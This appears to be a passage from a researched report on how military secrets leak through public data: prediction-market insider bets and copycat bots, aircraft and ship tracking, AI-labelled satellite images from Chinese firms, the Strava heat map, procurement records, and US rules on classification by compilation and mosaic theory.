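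The features the researchers did not select for are more informative. *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's summary of the August results, notes that Orcas were more likely than other long-shot bettors to fund their accounts from well-known exchanges and to convert their winnings into ordinary money. This suggests that they came to Polymarket for one purpose and didn't regularly use cryptocurrency. More than half of the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account. That is also suspicious, but less so than it seems, because new accounts have usually placed few bets, and a perfect record is easier to achieve with few bets.

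Repeated success by one person would be harder to attribute to luck. *Profiting from War*, an investigation by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective with the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found nine linked accounts that had made more than $2.4 million, almost entirely from bets on American military operations. If one person or group ran all nine, they were either very well informed or very good at inferring operations from public data.

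The plausibility of the second explanation depends on the operation. For the June 2025 strikes, the United States sent decoy bombers in one direction while stealth aircraft flew in from far away, with no visible buildup in the region just beforehand. The public knew that an attack was possible but had little information about the hour. Before the strikes of 28 February 2026, however, the buildup and Trump's deadline were public, and Grok named the right day from the news. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes six new wallets that earned about $1.2 million by betting, in the hours before those strikes, that the attack would come by that date. An outsider could have had good reasons to make that bet. It is harder to explain in this way why six newly created wallets made it within hours of the attack, but the ledger can't show which explanation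 is right.

A single case can be ambiguous. One of the wallets from June 2025 belonged to a user called "Skoobidoobnj", who began betting on an American strike about ten hours before it happened, staked nearly $9,000 at odds of around one in ten and won over $100,000. That looks like an insider's trade, but a year later the same user was still betting on elections, politics and headlines, as an enthusiast would.

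The Orca rule also misses people. Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, notes that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the American soldier whom prosecutors accuse of betting on the Venezuela raid, is not among the 152 because he built up his position more slowly. The researchers say that luck may explain some Orcas and that not every insider is an Orca. Nobody knows what share of the 152 are insiders, so the list is more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for estimating how many soldiers bet. Polymarket seems to have had similar suspicions. The Washington Examiner's *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ* reports that the company had referred dozens of the accounts to the Justice Department before the study appeared. This doesn't independently confirm guilt, though, because the company could see the same suspicious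 bets.

### How copycats make a bet easier to see

Other traders often notice a bet of a few thousand dollars, even among the billions wagered on Polymarket, because they are looking for bets that may be based on inside information. The April study mentions AI bots designed to detect possible insider trading and alert their users so they can bet the same way.

Gillison reports that in June 2025, hours before the strikes on Iran, an Orca bet on American military action, and then a bot staked $200,000 and a whale $100,000 on the same outcome. Before the February 2026 strikes, bots and whales again followed a series of Orca bets with long shots of their own, and such copying is legal.

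Suppose a cook on the Vessa navy's flagship bets $3,000 on a landing by 15 May. A bot detects a single large bet from a new wallet and bets $50,000 on the same outcome. The price jumps from 10 cents to 30, other traders notice, and a newspaper reports a surge in betting on an attack. The gang on the island can read that report even if it has never looked at a blockchain. The cook leaked the secret, and outsiders who knew nothing about the navy's plans spread it further by copying the cook's bet.

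The bot's bet and the jump in price happened only because of the cook's bet, so all three should count as one sign, as the tugs and the blood order do under a standing order.

The evidence that traders copy insiders is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers inferred the copying from the order of the bets, and a whale that bets an hour after an Orca might have reacted to the same news. Copying also doesn't seem easy to profit from. Whales and bots earn most of the total profits because they bet so much, but their average returns were -2 and -1 percent, respectively, compared with 132 percent for Orcas. If unusual bets reliably revealed secrets, the professionals who follow them should earn higher returns.

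Foreign intelligence services can use less reliable signals than traders can. In its summary of *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective argues that if speculators can spot insider bets and act on them in real time, armies and spies can too. About half of the long-shot bets on military action lost, so treating each one as a warning would produce many false alarms. But an air defense commander who can easily raise the alert level can tolerate them. The researchers show that a foreign service could read these signals, but not that one has.

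Prediction markets also complicate tests of AI forecasting. A model that copies a market price picks up any inside information reflected in that price. If it then predicts an attack correctly, its answer looks like inference from public data, even though it relied partly on a leak. A navy that wants to know how it was found out would need to tell the two apart, since hiding the tug roster would not stop a crew member from betting on Polymarket.

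### The cases in court

Criminal investigators can sometimes identify who is behind a wallet, which statistics can't do. The best-known defendant is Van Dyke, a 38-year-old Special Forces master sergeant. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid in Caracas on 3 January 2026 in which American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the indictment, he had signed nondisclosure agreements covering the mission as recently as 8 December and opened a Polymarket account on 26 December. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that he allegedly made 13 purchases between 27 December and 2 January, spending a total of $33,934 and making a profit of about $409,881. Prosecutors say he bet, among other things, that Maduro would be out of power by 31 January.

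The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* lists five charges against Van Dyke. Two are for allegedly stealing government information and using it for personal gain. The other three are wire fraud, commodities fraud and an unlawful transaction with the proceeds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, also sued him. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that these were the commission's first insider-trading charges over event contracts.

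Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the case, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026.

Much of the trial will depend on whether the bets were swaps under American commodities law. Swaps include contracts whose payment depends on an event with potential economic consequences. Prosecutors say the bets qualify, while the defense calls them gambling. Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, describes an October hearing at which a defense lawyer argued that Maduro's removal had no direct economic effect, and Judge Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil. Garnett left the question for the trial. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) says the answer could decide three of the five charges.

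The defense also uses the difference between a leak and an inference. Without conceding that Van Dyke made the trades, his lawyers suggest that he could have relied on public information. "Our defense is that all of this information was out there," one of them, Mark Geragos, told the court. Someone who made the same 13 trades after only reading the news would have had no classified information to misuse. The same explanation is a problem for the statistical studies, but the jury will have more evidence than a win rate. If prosecutors can prove that Van Dyke knew the plan before he bet, it will be much harder to believe that he worked out the date from the news.

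Geragos has also said that Van Dyke never disclosed details of the operation and so did not break his nondisclosure agreements. The judge ruled that the defense may not present this argument to the jury as an answer to insider trading. The argument is also weak on OPSEC grounds, because a dated bet on a public ledger can reveal something about a raid even if the trader never describes it. However, none of the five charges against Van Dyke is for warning Venezuela, and the raid succeeded.

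Israel also has several cases. By June 2026 it had indicted a reservist for allegedly betting on military information. Nieberg reports that it charged an air force officer with similar crimes in May, and that police arrested another airman in August on suspicion of using sensitive information to bet on attacks on Iran and Yemen. The officer charged in May claimed in his defense that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling." He has an obvious reason to say this, but if even a small part of it is true, insiders are much more common among military bettors than the few prosecutions suggest. A Pentagon official also told CBS that Van Dyke was a "small fish" and that there were "dozens" of similar cases.

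The Israeli cases also mean that a government cannot protect a joint operation by watching only its own soldiers. The United States and Israel attacked Iran together in February 2026, so people in two countries could have known the date.

### Stocks and oil

An insider could also trade in ordinary financial markets. Someone who expects a war in the Persian Gulf might buy oil futures, which are agreements to buy oil later at a price set today. Someone who expects an attack on a country might bet against its companies. These markets are much larger than prediction markets, so a trader can make larger trades without being noticed. The profit per dollar is usually smaller, because news of a strike may raise the price of oil by a tenth, while a 10-cent contract on the strike itself pays ten times its price.

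Such trades are also weaker evidence for an outsider. A contract on "US strikes Iran by February 28?" concerns only one event, but oil prices depend on weather, sanctions, production quotas and many other factors, any of which might explain a large purchase. Prices and volumes are public, but usually only brokers and regulators can see the traders' names.

The most famous suspicious trades had an innocent explanation. Shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, traders bought an unusual number of put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on the parent company of United Airlines. The 9/11 Commission found that a single American institutional investor with no ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95 percent of the options purchased on 6 September. As part of the same strategy, the investor also bought shares in American Airlines, which would have made no sense for someone who knew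 about the attacks. The public could not have learned this from the trading records, which did not include the investor's other positions or its reasons.

### What governments and markets can do

In October 2026 the Pentagon banned service members from betting on inside information. American law already forbade soldiers to use nonpublic government information for private gain, so the ban mainly makes the rule harder to misunderstand. That may help in court. Van Dyke's lawyers intend to argue that people did not widely regard such betting by soldiers as illegal or improper, and later defendants will find that argument harder to make. The ban doesn't bind Israeli officers, though, and it works only if somebody can connect a wallet to a soldier.

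Identity checks would help with that. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, requires government-issued identification, but Polymarket's international platform does not. The Collective's researchers traced money to and from suspicious wallets, often to companies that pool the funds of thousands of customers, where only investigators with legal powers could trace it further. Checks would shorten this search, make it harder for one person to run nine accounts, and deter insiders who count on staying anonymous. But an insider could still ask a relative to place the bet, and identifying the insider months later wouldn't protect an operation that took place the morning after the bet.

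Withholding payouts would reduce insiders' motive to bet more quickly. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective proposes that platforms hold the winnings from suspicious bets until they have verified the bettor's identity and checked for conflicts of interest. Unlike universal identity checks, this would burden only a few customers. Some would be skilled or lucky outsiders who had done nothing wrong, and there might be many of them, given how many innocent wallets can have perfect records. They would get their money late, which seems tolerable if the reviews are quick. But the bet would still be public before the operation, so the measure protects the secret only if it discourages the insider from betting.

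Platforms could also offer less precise questions. A market on whether troops will land on Vessa this year would pay an insider less than a market on whether they will land on 12 May, and the gang could learn much less from a bet in it. The April study recommends this where an outright ban isn't feasible.

A ban on markets about war is the strongest measure. By August the researchers had concluded that only bans could deal with the problem, because every other measure leaves the bets visible to anyone who wants to copy or study them. A ban would remove the insider's easiest way to profit and the signal that outsiders read. It would also stop honest outsiders from betting and deprive the public of a forecast that might help an aid worker decide whether to leave a city. Investigators would lose the public ledger, which the researchers used to find the suspicious wallets. Some insiders would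 presumably move to foreign sites or oil futures. A move to oil might still improve secrecy, because a trade there is harder to notice and reveals less about the plan.

Three bills were before the US Congress in April 2026. The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act would forbid federal officials and staff to trade on government policy and political outcomes when they have nonpublic information. The BETS OFF Act would ban betting on war, terrorism, assassination and government actions, along with any event whose outcome an individual could know or control. The Prediction Markets Are Gambling Act concerns sports and casino-style games, so it would do little to protect military secrets. If the only worry is that officials enrich themselves, the first bill is probably enough, provided someone can identify those who do. A government that mainly wants to keep an enemy from learning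 about operations from its soldiers' bets has a stronger reason to prefer the second.

The Van Dyke verdict may affect this choice, though neither outcome would make it illegal for outsiders to watch the ledger and draw conclusions. If the jury decides that his bets were not swaps, prosecutors will find it harder to use commodities law against the next soldier, and Congress will have more reason to write a rule. If the jury decides they were swaps, the CFTC will have a stronger case for policing these markets, as it already wants to do.

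## Aircraft, ships, satellite images and procurement records

Most public traces of secret operations come from routine work. Aircraft and ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, satellite companies sell pictures of the ground, and government offices advertise contracts so that suppliers can compete. In 2026 two Chinese companies applied AI to aircraft, ship and satellite data and published the positions of American forces before and during the war with Iran.

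### Aircraft broadcasts

Most airliners and many other aircraft carry ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), a transmitter that repeatedly sends out the aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed. Aircraft in certain US airspace have had to carry it since January 2020, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signals, and websites combine data from many receivers into public maps. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on predicting flight paths, used one such site to record the traffic around San Francisco Bay every two seconds.

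A flight track shows where an aircraft went, but not why it flew or who was on board. The way an aircraft flies can reveal its type. *Classi-Fly* (2019) used machine learning on flight behavior to sort aircraft into categories such as fighters, tankers and military transports. But some military aircraft can both carry cargo and refuel other planes, so even a correct identification may not reveal the mission.

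A missing track is only weak evidence that nothing flew. An FAA rule (2019) lets government aircraft on sensitive missions turn off their transmitters, and some places have no receivers. *Stone Soup* (2025), a paper on tracking software, also warns that attackers can jam real broadcasts or add aircraft that don't exist.

The best-known false alarm came from the decoy B-2 bombers used in the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The decoys flew west from Missouri over the Pacific while the strike force flew east over the Atlantic. Observers correctly detected the westward flight but misinterpreted its purpose. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports that the Pentagon sent the decoys to mislead people who were using flight-tracking software to watch the area around the bombers' base.

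### Ship broadcasts

AIS, the Automatic Identification System, does the same job at sea. International rules require most large commercial ships to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, and the crew types in a destination. Coastal stations and satellites collect the signals, and companies sell them to shippers, insurers and commodity traders. Warships are exempt and often sail without broadcasting. In the Vessa example, a ship-tracking site would probably show the two tugs at work at 2 a.m. even if it didn't show the warships they were moving.

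AIS positions come from each ship's own satellite navigation, so anyone who disrupts it also corrupts the public record. This happened on a large scale during the Iran war. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, counted more than 1,650 affected vessels on 7 March 2026 (*GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*). In May, tracking data showed about 120 ships in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently traveling at nearly 50 knots, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026).

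A false ship position is harder to notice at sea than in a desert. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News. Someone who saw only the AIS data could have believed that NATO was provoking Russia. Matching positions from many ships don't prove that the data is real, because one source of interference can misplace a hundred ships at once.

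### Satellite images

Until the early 2010s, only governments had frequent satellite images that showed details about a meter across, according to Ifri (2026), a French institute for international relations. Companies such as Vantor and Planet Labs in the United States and Airbus in Europe now sell such images to farmers, insurers, journalists and armies. The resolution, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers, determines what a viewer can recognize. Analysts typically study military bases at about 0.3 meters and look for ships in broader images at 3 to 10 meters, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China.

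A satellite image shows what was in the open at one moment. The gaps between images are shrinking. Chinese state media say that the country's largest commercial satellite constellation can photograph any place up to 40 times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper. But ordinary cameras can't see through clouds or roofs, and no image directly shows what people have decided. An expert quoted in SPIE's *Satellite warriors* explains that analysts never see a nuclear weapon, so they look for signs such as a larger factory or a rebuilt missile base and infer the rest.

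Military exercises and threats are the typical causes of false alarms, because they require the same equipment in the same places as an attack. In late 2021 and early 2022, the US government released commercial satellite images of Russian troops near Ukraine to convince European leaders that an invasion was coming, while the Kremlin said the troops were on exercises. Russia did invade, but the images alone could not have shown whether the troops were there for an exercise or an attack.

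Forged images are another problem. After a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026, news reports used an image with AI-generated smoke and fires. According to ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, Vantor compared the image with its own picture from the same day and found that it did not show Niamey's airport.

### What MizarVision published

MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, obtains satellite images from others and owns no satellites itself. It uses AI to find and label military equipment in the images, and combines the results with ADS-B and AIS data. It first posted on X on 24 February 2026, four days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

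Two days later MizarVision posted pictures of the aircraft carriers Gerald R. Ford, with planes on its deck, and Abraham Lincoln, apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman. On 27 February it reported eleven F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda air base in Israel, seven parked and four on the runway. The war began about 24 hours later. By then MizarVision had also counted seven E-3 radar planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. On 28 February it posted the positions of the Patriot air defense batteries around al-Udeid, the largest American base in the region.

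In a small example of the mosaic effect, MizarVision used images and flight-tracking software to follow an American patrol plane from Bahrain to part of the Arabian Sea, and concluded that the plane was probably protecting the carrier Lincoln. Neither the flight nor the carrier's position would have shown this alone. However, as FlightGlobal notes, people already knew that the Lincoln was operating there, so the analysis revealed more about the plane's mission than about the ship's location.

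The posts added much detail to an already public buildup, but revealed little about whether or when an attack would come. The F-22s might have been on the same runway even if President Trump had only wanted to frighten Iran into a deal. The company's pictures of Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island where the United States leases an air base from Britain, could even have misled a reader, because they showed American fighters, tankers and transports there on 26 February, when the British government was still refusing to let the United States use the island for strikes on Iran. Britain allowed this only on 1 March, after the war had begun.

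The same details became more dangerous once the war had started, because someone planning a missile strike needs to know where the radar planes are parked.

It is less clear how much the AI contributed. The strongest case for its importance is in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (2026), where Villanueva, a lawyer, argues that a raw image is useful only to someone with the expertise to read it, while a labeled one is close to finished intelligence. Software can also check thousands of pictures for a single carrier. But a trained person could have counted eleven fighters on an airfield, and the Wall Street Journal could not independently verify MizarVision's claims. Outsiders can't tell how accurate the software is without a count of the aircraft it missed or mislabeled.

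MizarVision later claimed to have found patterns in American bombing. Stealth bombers very rarely broadcast their positions on missions, but the tankers that refuel them often do. According to The EurAsian Times, the company compared the tankers' movements with known or suspected bomber flights and divided the refueling operation into three phases. The Purple Dragon team had found something similar in Vietnam, where support work, rather than the aircraft themselves, gave away missions. But MizarVision published its analysis after the strikes, when it already knew what to look for. Tankers also refuel fighters and patrol planes, so someone using their movements to predict the next bombing raid would have had many false alarms.

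### Jing'an and the stealth bombers

Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou company, made the bolder claim on 2 March that it had reconstructed the return flight of American B-2 bombers from Iran and intercepted their radio communications. "In the eyes of AI, there is no absolute 'stealth,'" it wrote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*.

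The recording was real, but Jing'an probably hadn't intercepted it. Kharon, a research company that studies sanctions and security risks, found that aviation enthusiasts had posted the same clip on X a day earlier. B-2 crews talk by radio during takeoff and landing, and their call signs are sent over channels that aren't secret. Joseph Wen, who studies the Chinese military from open sources, thinks Jing'an inferred the route, probably from the bombers' mission to Iran in 2025. The route may still have been roughly right, since air forces reuse routes, but that would not mean anyone had detected a stealth aircraft. Jing'an deleted the post and later put up a version without the B-2 details.

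The company also claims to have tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft between late January and early February, recording over 100,000 movements. This claim is more plausible because the company says it used ship and flight data. But the number of movements recorded doesn't show how many of its conclusions were correct, and Kharon considers the company's claims about its tracking system impossible to verify independently.

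Both companies have reasons to exaggerate. Jing'an lists the Chinese military among its clients and has received local government subsidies. MizarVision advertises on its website that it tracks American forces. Some American analysts suspect that Beijing wanted to show off its intelligence capabilities, but a young company looking for customers would have behaved in much the same way.

### Did Iran use the images?

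The most direct claim that Iran used MizarVision's work comes from an unnamed source at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The source told the Australian broadcaster ABC in April that the company was providing intelligence that "informs missile and unmanned aerial vehicle [drone] targeting protocols", and that the DIA believed it was doing so maliciously. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* describes this as an assessment that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were actively using the data to plan strikes. The quoted words are vaguer, with no mention of a specific strike or the basis for the DIA's belief.

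The House Select Committee on China (2026) offered circumstantial evidence in a letter to the Pentagon, noting that Iran had hit the same types of aircraft at Prince Sultan that MizarVision had labeled. But *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (The Irish Times, 2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, reports that, according to leaked documents, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had secretly acquired their own Chinese-built satellite in late 2024. Its images had a resolution of about half a meter, good enough to identify aircraft.

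| Date in 2026 | Events at Prince Sultan Air Base |
|---|---|
| Late February | MizarVision posts images with seven E-3 radar planes and over a dozen tankers labeled |
| 13 to 15 March | Iran's own satellite photographs the base on each of the three days |
| 14 March | Trump confirms that Iran has hit American planes there; five tankers are damaged |
| 27 March | Another Iranian strike damages at least five tankers and destroys an E-3 |

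The match between the labels and the targets is weak evidence that Iran used the labelled images. Radar planes and tankers are among the most valuable aircraft on any base, so Iran would probably have chosen them whichever images it used. Pictures from late February were also a month old by 27 March, although MizarVision kept posting new ones. Iran also had people watching American bases, and The Washington Post reported that Russia was giving it targeting information.

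Iran could still have used free, labelled pictures to decide where to point its own satellite or to check its agents' reports, but it probably could have carried out the strikes without them. When the State Department imposed sanctions on several companies in May, its *Fact Sheet* (2026) described MizarVision as having "published open-source images". It made more direct accusations against two others, saying that the Earth Eye, which built Iran's satellite, had provided images to Iran and that Chang Guang, which runs China's largest commercial constellation, had collected images to meet Iranian requests.

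### Where the images came from

MizarVision told a newspaper that it used both Western and Chinese sources but would not say which images came from which. Hu Bo, a Chinese expert on satellite imagery, told Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" that the pictures of American forces came from American and European satellites. His main argument is that an analyst can estimate where the camera was from the angle and time of a picture, then check public orbital data to see which satellites were there.

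The companies denied any part in it. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet Labs said MizarVision was not a client, and that Planet had checked the wartime images and found they were not its own. The House committee then pointed to Airbus, which said the committee's letter contained many inaccuracies.

The committee's case against Airbus is not strong. Its researcher simulated the paths of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours and found a window of about ten hours each day when at least one of them could have photographed Prince Sultan. Saudi Arabia has less than twelve hours of daylight in late February, so nearly any daytime picture would have fallen within a window. The committee also argued that Chinese satellites could not capture details smaller than a meter, but the half-meter images from Iran's Chinese-built satellite seem to contradict this. Hu's argument from the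 orbits doesn't depend on that claim, but he has not identified a supplier either.

To protect a base, the US government can ask American satellite companies to withhold their images, and Planet Labs did withhold images during the war. The government has much less influence over a Chinese operator.

### China's surprise in Venezuela

MizarVision says it tracked the American military buildup before the capture of Nicolás Maduro "months in advance". Analysts who doubt these companies point to the Chinese government's actions around the raid. ICDS's *Will China shed tears over Maduro?* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's special envoy met Maduro in Caracas at 5:30 p.m. on 2 January, just over eight hours before American helicopters landed at Maduro's compound. China then called the raid "deeply shocking", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China condemns U.S. strike in Venezuela after top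 diplomat met with Maduro* (2026).

Governments often say they are shocked, so the statement proves little. The meeting is better evidence, because Beijing is unlikely to have sent an envoy to Caracas if it had expected a raid that night. The company's claim could still be true. The company may have watched ships gather for months without learning what they would do or when, and the Chinese government may not have relied on its work. The raid is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that AI can infer an operation's date from public tracking data than against the claim that it can follow a buildup.

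### The Strava heat map

People found military bases in public data well before companies offered AI for the purpose. In November 2017 Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, published a world map of its users' routes. The map combined about a billion recordings into glowing lines and left out names and private activities. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, wondered whether it showed American soldiers, zoomed in on Syria and found the outlines of bases.

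On Strava's map, a bright loop in London meant a popular park. In rural Afghanistan or eastern Syria, hardly anyone except foreign soldiers and contractors used the app, so a similar loop was strong evidence of a foreign base. Each soldier had shared only a run, but Strava combined the runs without realizing what they would show together. One curious person then spotted the bases without any special software.

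Satellite images already showed many of the bases. The map added the paths people used inside and around them, which could help someone plan an ambush. It combined recordings from several years, so it couldn't show whether a base was still in use, and some of the activity may have come from aid workers or oil workers rather than soldiers. The Pentagon responded in August 2018 by forbidding deployed personnel to use location features on their devices in operational areas.

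### Contract notices and spending databases

Governments publish two main kinds of procurement record: contract notices, which invite companies to bid, and spending databases, which show taxpayers what the government bought and from whom. In the United States, the main sites are SAM.gov for notices and USAspending.gov for spending. A notice may give the buyer, the goods, the quantity and the place of delivery, sometimes months in advance. The hospital's blood order in the Vessa example is such a record.

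Procurement records have large gaps. Governments leave out secret contracts, and the US Defense Department's awards normally appear in the public data only after 90 days. A notice shows that an office planned to buy something, but the office may cancel the purchase or put the goods in a warehouse. American agencies also buy unusually large amounts in September, because much of their unspent money expires at the end of the month, so a rush of orders then may have nothing to do with an operation.

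Procurement records helped expose China's secret mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. In May 2018 the German researcher Adrian Zenz published an analysis of 73 government procurement notices for building and equipping "re-education" facilities, for projects worth about 680 million yuan (108 million dollars). Many listed walls, barbed wire, watchtowers and surveillance systems. Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, used such notices to work out where facilities were and then found them in satellite images. In August a Chinese official told a United Nations committee that there were no re-education centers. By October the regional government was openly defending the facilities as vocational training centers.

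A single procurement notice would have proved little, because a school might need a wall and a police station might need surveillance cameras. Dozens of notices for the same unusual combination were much stronger evidence. Satellite images then showed that the places had been built, which the notices couldn't show. Neither source revealed what happened inside, so that information had to come from former detainees.

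In 2020 the journalist Joseph Cox used American contract records to expose a secretive purchase by US Special Operations Command. It had bought access to Locate X, a product that draws on location data from ordinary phone apps. A spokesman confirmed the purchase. The records did not show where the command was using the tool.

The camps took months to build and stayed in place for years, which gave researchers time to find the notices and check them. A raid may take only weeks to prepare and may use equipment the forces already own. Procurement records are therefore probably much better at revealing a new site or capability than at revealing the date of an attack.

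## When unclassified facts may be classified or withheld together

American officials have two legal tools against the mosaic effect. Classification by compilation makes a collection of records secret while each record in it stays unclassified. Mosaic theory, which developed in court cases, is the argument that an agency may withhold a record that is harmless on its own because someone could combine it with other information to work out a secret. Both tools apply to what the government itself releases. Inferring a secret from public records is a separate legal matter, and American law does not restrict most people or models that do it.

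### The tests for classifying a collection

The rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which defines the three classification levels. Suppose the Vessa navy follows the same order, and an officer in its supply office has put four unclassified navy records into one spreadsheet: fuel for the landing ships on 11 May, canceled leave for the marines from 10 to 14 May, the naval hospital's blood order for 12 to 14 May, and a request for tide tables for Vessa's north beach. Each row is routine, but together they suggest that marines will land on Vessa around 12 May.

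| Test in the order | Result for the spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| An official with classification authority makes the decision | The supply officer lacks that authority, so must protect the spreadsheet and send it to someone who has it |
| The government owns, produced or controls the information | The navy produced all four records |
| The information fits one of eight categories | It concerns military plans and operations |
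| Disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage that the official can identify or describe | The gang would fortify the beach, and more marines would die |
| The compilation reveals an additional association or relationship | It links a unit, a place and a date |
| The individual items don't already reveal it | No row mentions a landing |

The spreadsheet passes the tests and would probably be classified Secret. The last two tests come from section 1.7(e), the order's rule on compilations, and small changes to the spreadsheet would make it fail them. If the tide-table request said "for the landing on 12 May", that row would reveal the plan by itself, and the navy should classify that row. If the spreadsheet listed every fuel delivery of the past five years, it would be longer but might reveal nothing new. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing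 a Security Classification Guide* (2025) warns officials against classifying data merely because there is a lot of it in one place, and they have to be able to explain the damage its release would cause.

The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. An admiral could not classify the spreadsheet merely because it would show the navy running out of fuel. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified. But the order says this rule creates no rights subject to judicial review, so nobody can enforce it in court.

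These tests don't include a probability threshold. The order's test is whether a compilation "reveals" an association, but it doesn't specify how sure a reader would have to be. The same four rows could also come before an exercise, so they can only make a landing more or less likely. Two officials could both follow the order even if one classified a compilation that made the landing 30 percent likely and the other waited for 70 percent.

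Executive Order 13526 seems to stand as written in 2009. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) reported that the Biden administration planned to publish revised rules by the end of 2024. In August 2026, however, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), still gave the order as the source of the rules. ISOO supervises the classification system, so it would presumably know of a replacement. The federal marking rules in the eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, current to the same month, also repeat the order's eight categories unchanged.

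### Marking a collection whose parts are all unclassified

Officials normally mark each paragraph or row of a document with its own classification level, and the whole document takes the highest of these. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the overall marking of a compilation shows the level of the compilation, even if every portion is unclassified and marked "(U)". The document must also explain when the portions form a classified compilation and when they don't.

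The Vessa spreadsheet would therefore have "(U)" beside all four rows and "Secret" at the top and bottom of the page. Its reason line would cite the category for military plans, and its declassification line could read "Completion of Operation", an example from the regulations. The Pentagon also wants a latest possible date beside any such event. The explanation might be that the beach and any of the dates are Secret together, though each row is unclassified alone.

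The Pentagon asks officials to record such decisions in a security classification guide, which others on a program use to decide what to mark and how. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012) requires anyone who later copies one row into a memo to consult the explanation on the spreadsheet and, if it isn't clear enough, contact the person who wrote it.

This works tolerably well for a single document with a careful reader, but less well when the rows are shared separately. A clerk may copy the fuel delivery into one unclassified email and the beach into another, and each email will follow the rules. Similarly, when a database system can't determine the right marking for a search result, the regulations require it to use the highest classification of anything in the database. If every record is unclassified, the system will mark the result unclassified by default, even if it combines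 four records that together reveal a secret.

The explanations also need protection because they show a reader which facts to combine. The Department of Defense prohibits the public release of classification guides, even unclassified ones, partly because the items in a guide may together point to critical information.

Under the Pentagon's 2025 manual, officials are supposed to ask whether links between a program and already public information raise classification problems, and whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". The manual has no guidance on how to answer the second question, so the answer will depend on how much the official knows about AI models.

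Classifying the spreadsheet doesn't remove the public records it draws on. The hospital's order stays on its purchasing page, and the civilian harbor office keeps posting its tug roster. But the navy no longer combines the facts for outside readers, the way Strava did when it merged millions of runs into one map. This is useful if the other rows are internal records. If all four rows are public, an AI agent can rebuild the spreadsheet in minutes, and the classification mostly restricts the navy's own staff.

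### How the courts came to accept mosaic theory

Withholding is harder to justify when somebody requests only one row. FOIA lets anyone request federal records, and an agency that refuses must cite one of the law's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 7 covers certain law enforcement records. The requester may want only the blood order, which is harmless alone. To withhold it, the agency has to argue that it would reveal protected information when combined with other records, which the requester hasn't asked for and may not have.

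Courts first accepted this kind of reasoning in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a dispute over a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee who had signed an agreement to keep the agency's secrets. A federal appeals court upheld an order that he submit his writing to the agency before publication. It observed that the importance of one item often depends on knowing many others, so a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may look serious to someone who knows the wider context. The court gave this as a reason for judges to stay out of classification decisions, so from the beginning mosaic theory was also an argument about who should decide what stays secret.

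The CIA first demanded 339 deletions from the manuscript that Marchetti wrote with John Marks, a former State Department official, but reduced the number to 168 after negotiation. The agency apparently did not need about half of the deletions it had first called necessary, which suggests why somebody should check its decisions. The publisher printed the book in 1974 with blank spaces where the remaining cuts were.

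The mosaic metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War sued officials over the interception of their international messages, and the government refused to say whether it had intercepted any. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, accepted the refusal. Because the activists knew when and how they had sent their messages, confirming an interception could have revealed to foreign governments which channels the NSA was monitoring. The judges compared modern intelligence work to making a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces, and they already attributed this to "this age of computer technology".

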